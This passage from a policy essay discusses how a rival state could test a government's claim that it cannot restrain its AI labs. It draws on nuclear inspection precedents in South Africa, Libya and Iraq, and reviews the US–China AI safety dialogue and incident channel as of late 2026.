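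South Africa was more successful. It had built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993. The government then let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit any site it asked for, interview people who had worked on the programme, and study years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium. The inspectors could estimate how much enriched uranium the plant had made and compare that with what South Africa had left. The IAEA found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

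Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its banned weapons programmes. It handed over designs for a nuclear weapon, and American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment the next month. That was far more persuasive than claiming to have nothing. But a government can give up this much and still leave something out. In 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared.

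South Africa and Libya could show inspectors what they had given up, whereas Iraq had to prove that it no longer had banned weapons. A government that may one day say it cannot stop its AI labs should therefore keep dated copies of the orders it drafted, the legal advice that blocked them and its letters to the labs, so that inspectors have something to examine. A government that forged such a file would have to make it match court records, the labs' own correspondence and the memories of dozens of officials.

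### Innocent reasons to refuse

Even a sincere government may refuse inspectors, because a rival's inspectors could also be spies. A lab's trade secrets could help the rival's companies, and anyone who copied a model's weights would have the product of a training run that may have cost billions. Choussat and Khoja answer that such secrets are already poorly protected, since staff move between companies, and intelligence services can bribe insiders or hack the networks. That is a fair point, but permission to read everything would still give the rival more than it could steal, and could speed up its own labs, including any secret one.

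Military sites are a more serious difficulty because inspectors who came to count chips might learn where an army keeps its most important computers. When the United States adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention gives no such right. A rival that treated every refusal at a military base as proof of bad faith would have to judge the US position on chemical weapons the same way.

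A government may also refuse inspectors out of pride. Its leader may not survive politically if foreign officials are seen questioning the country's best engineers, particularly if the rival presents the visit as a rescue. But neither Beijing nor Washington rejects foreign inspectors on principle. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA inspects civil nuclear facilities in China, and Russian inspectors spent years counting warheads at American bases. Mutual visits are easier to accept than one-sided ones, so a rival that offers to open its own labs can fairly expect more cooperation. It can also make the first offer in private, so the other government can accept without seeming to give in.

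*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, outsiders may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules. That presumption is too harsh for a government that never agreed to inspections. The rival can learn more from what the government proposes instead. A government that fears theft can ask for inspectors from a neutral country, or let inspectors read files inside the lab on computers that cannot copy them. If it is worried about a military base, it can open the civilian labs first. A sincere government should be able to accept some arrangement of this kind, while one that is only pretending is likely to find a new objection to each.

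China has its own reasons to want access. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong complains that American institutions write the standards for judging American models, and that outsiders often cannot tell who carried out a safety assessment. A Chinese official could reasonably make the same complaint about an American claim that nobody in Washington can stop the labs.

### Help that rewards failure

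A rival can also give too much help. A government that receives help only while it cannot stop its labs may have little reason to succeed, as with military aid that lasts only as long as the terrorism it is meant to fight. The form of the help also matters. Inspectors, power meters and evidence that can be used in court are of little use except for restraining labs, but cash can pay for data centers, and chips donated for safety testing can end up training models.

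The larger drawback is delay. If a rival gives a government a year to put its inspectors to work, the labs have time for six 58-day training runs like the one in the earlier example. It would be safer to base the deadline on the labs' plans, for instance by setting it before the next large run begins, and to say in advance what will happen if the government misses it.

The rival should also ask for a complete list of what the government lacks before supplying any of it. Otherwise the government might say it needs evidence, then engineers once it has the evidence, then a law once it has the engineers. A sincere but disorganised government could do this once or twice, but if the list keeps growing each time the rival supplies something, the government is probably stalling.

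### What the US–China channel provides

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but there was no public sign of an agreement on access. The dialogue dates from the Beijing summit in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, while Washington issued no matching statement. Both governments confirmed the September agreement on an incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

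Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in a November speech. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. No public report seems to confirm that the dialogue held its planned November session or that the channel is working.

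None of these accounts mentions inspectors, visits to labs or access to company records. The exchange of testing methods comes closest to an offer of help. If one government later said it could not recognise a dangerous model, the other could ask what it had done with the methods it was given. The governments could also use the exchange to pass on evidence about a particular lab, which would make it harder for that lab's government to say it did not know.

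Governments could grant inspectors access later. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) advises states to build an incomplete system early, so that they can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. They could start small by defining an "incident" broadly enough to include a lab that defies its own government's order. A government that could not stop such a lab would then have a way to report the defiance before its rival found out.
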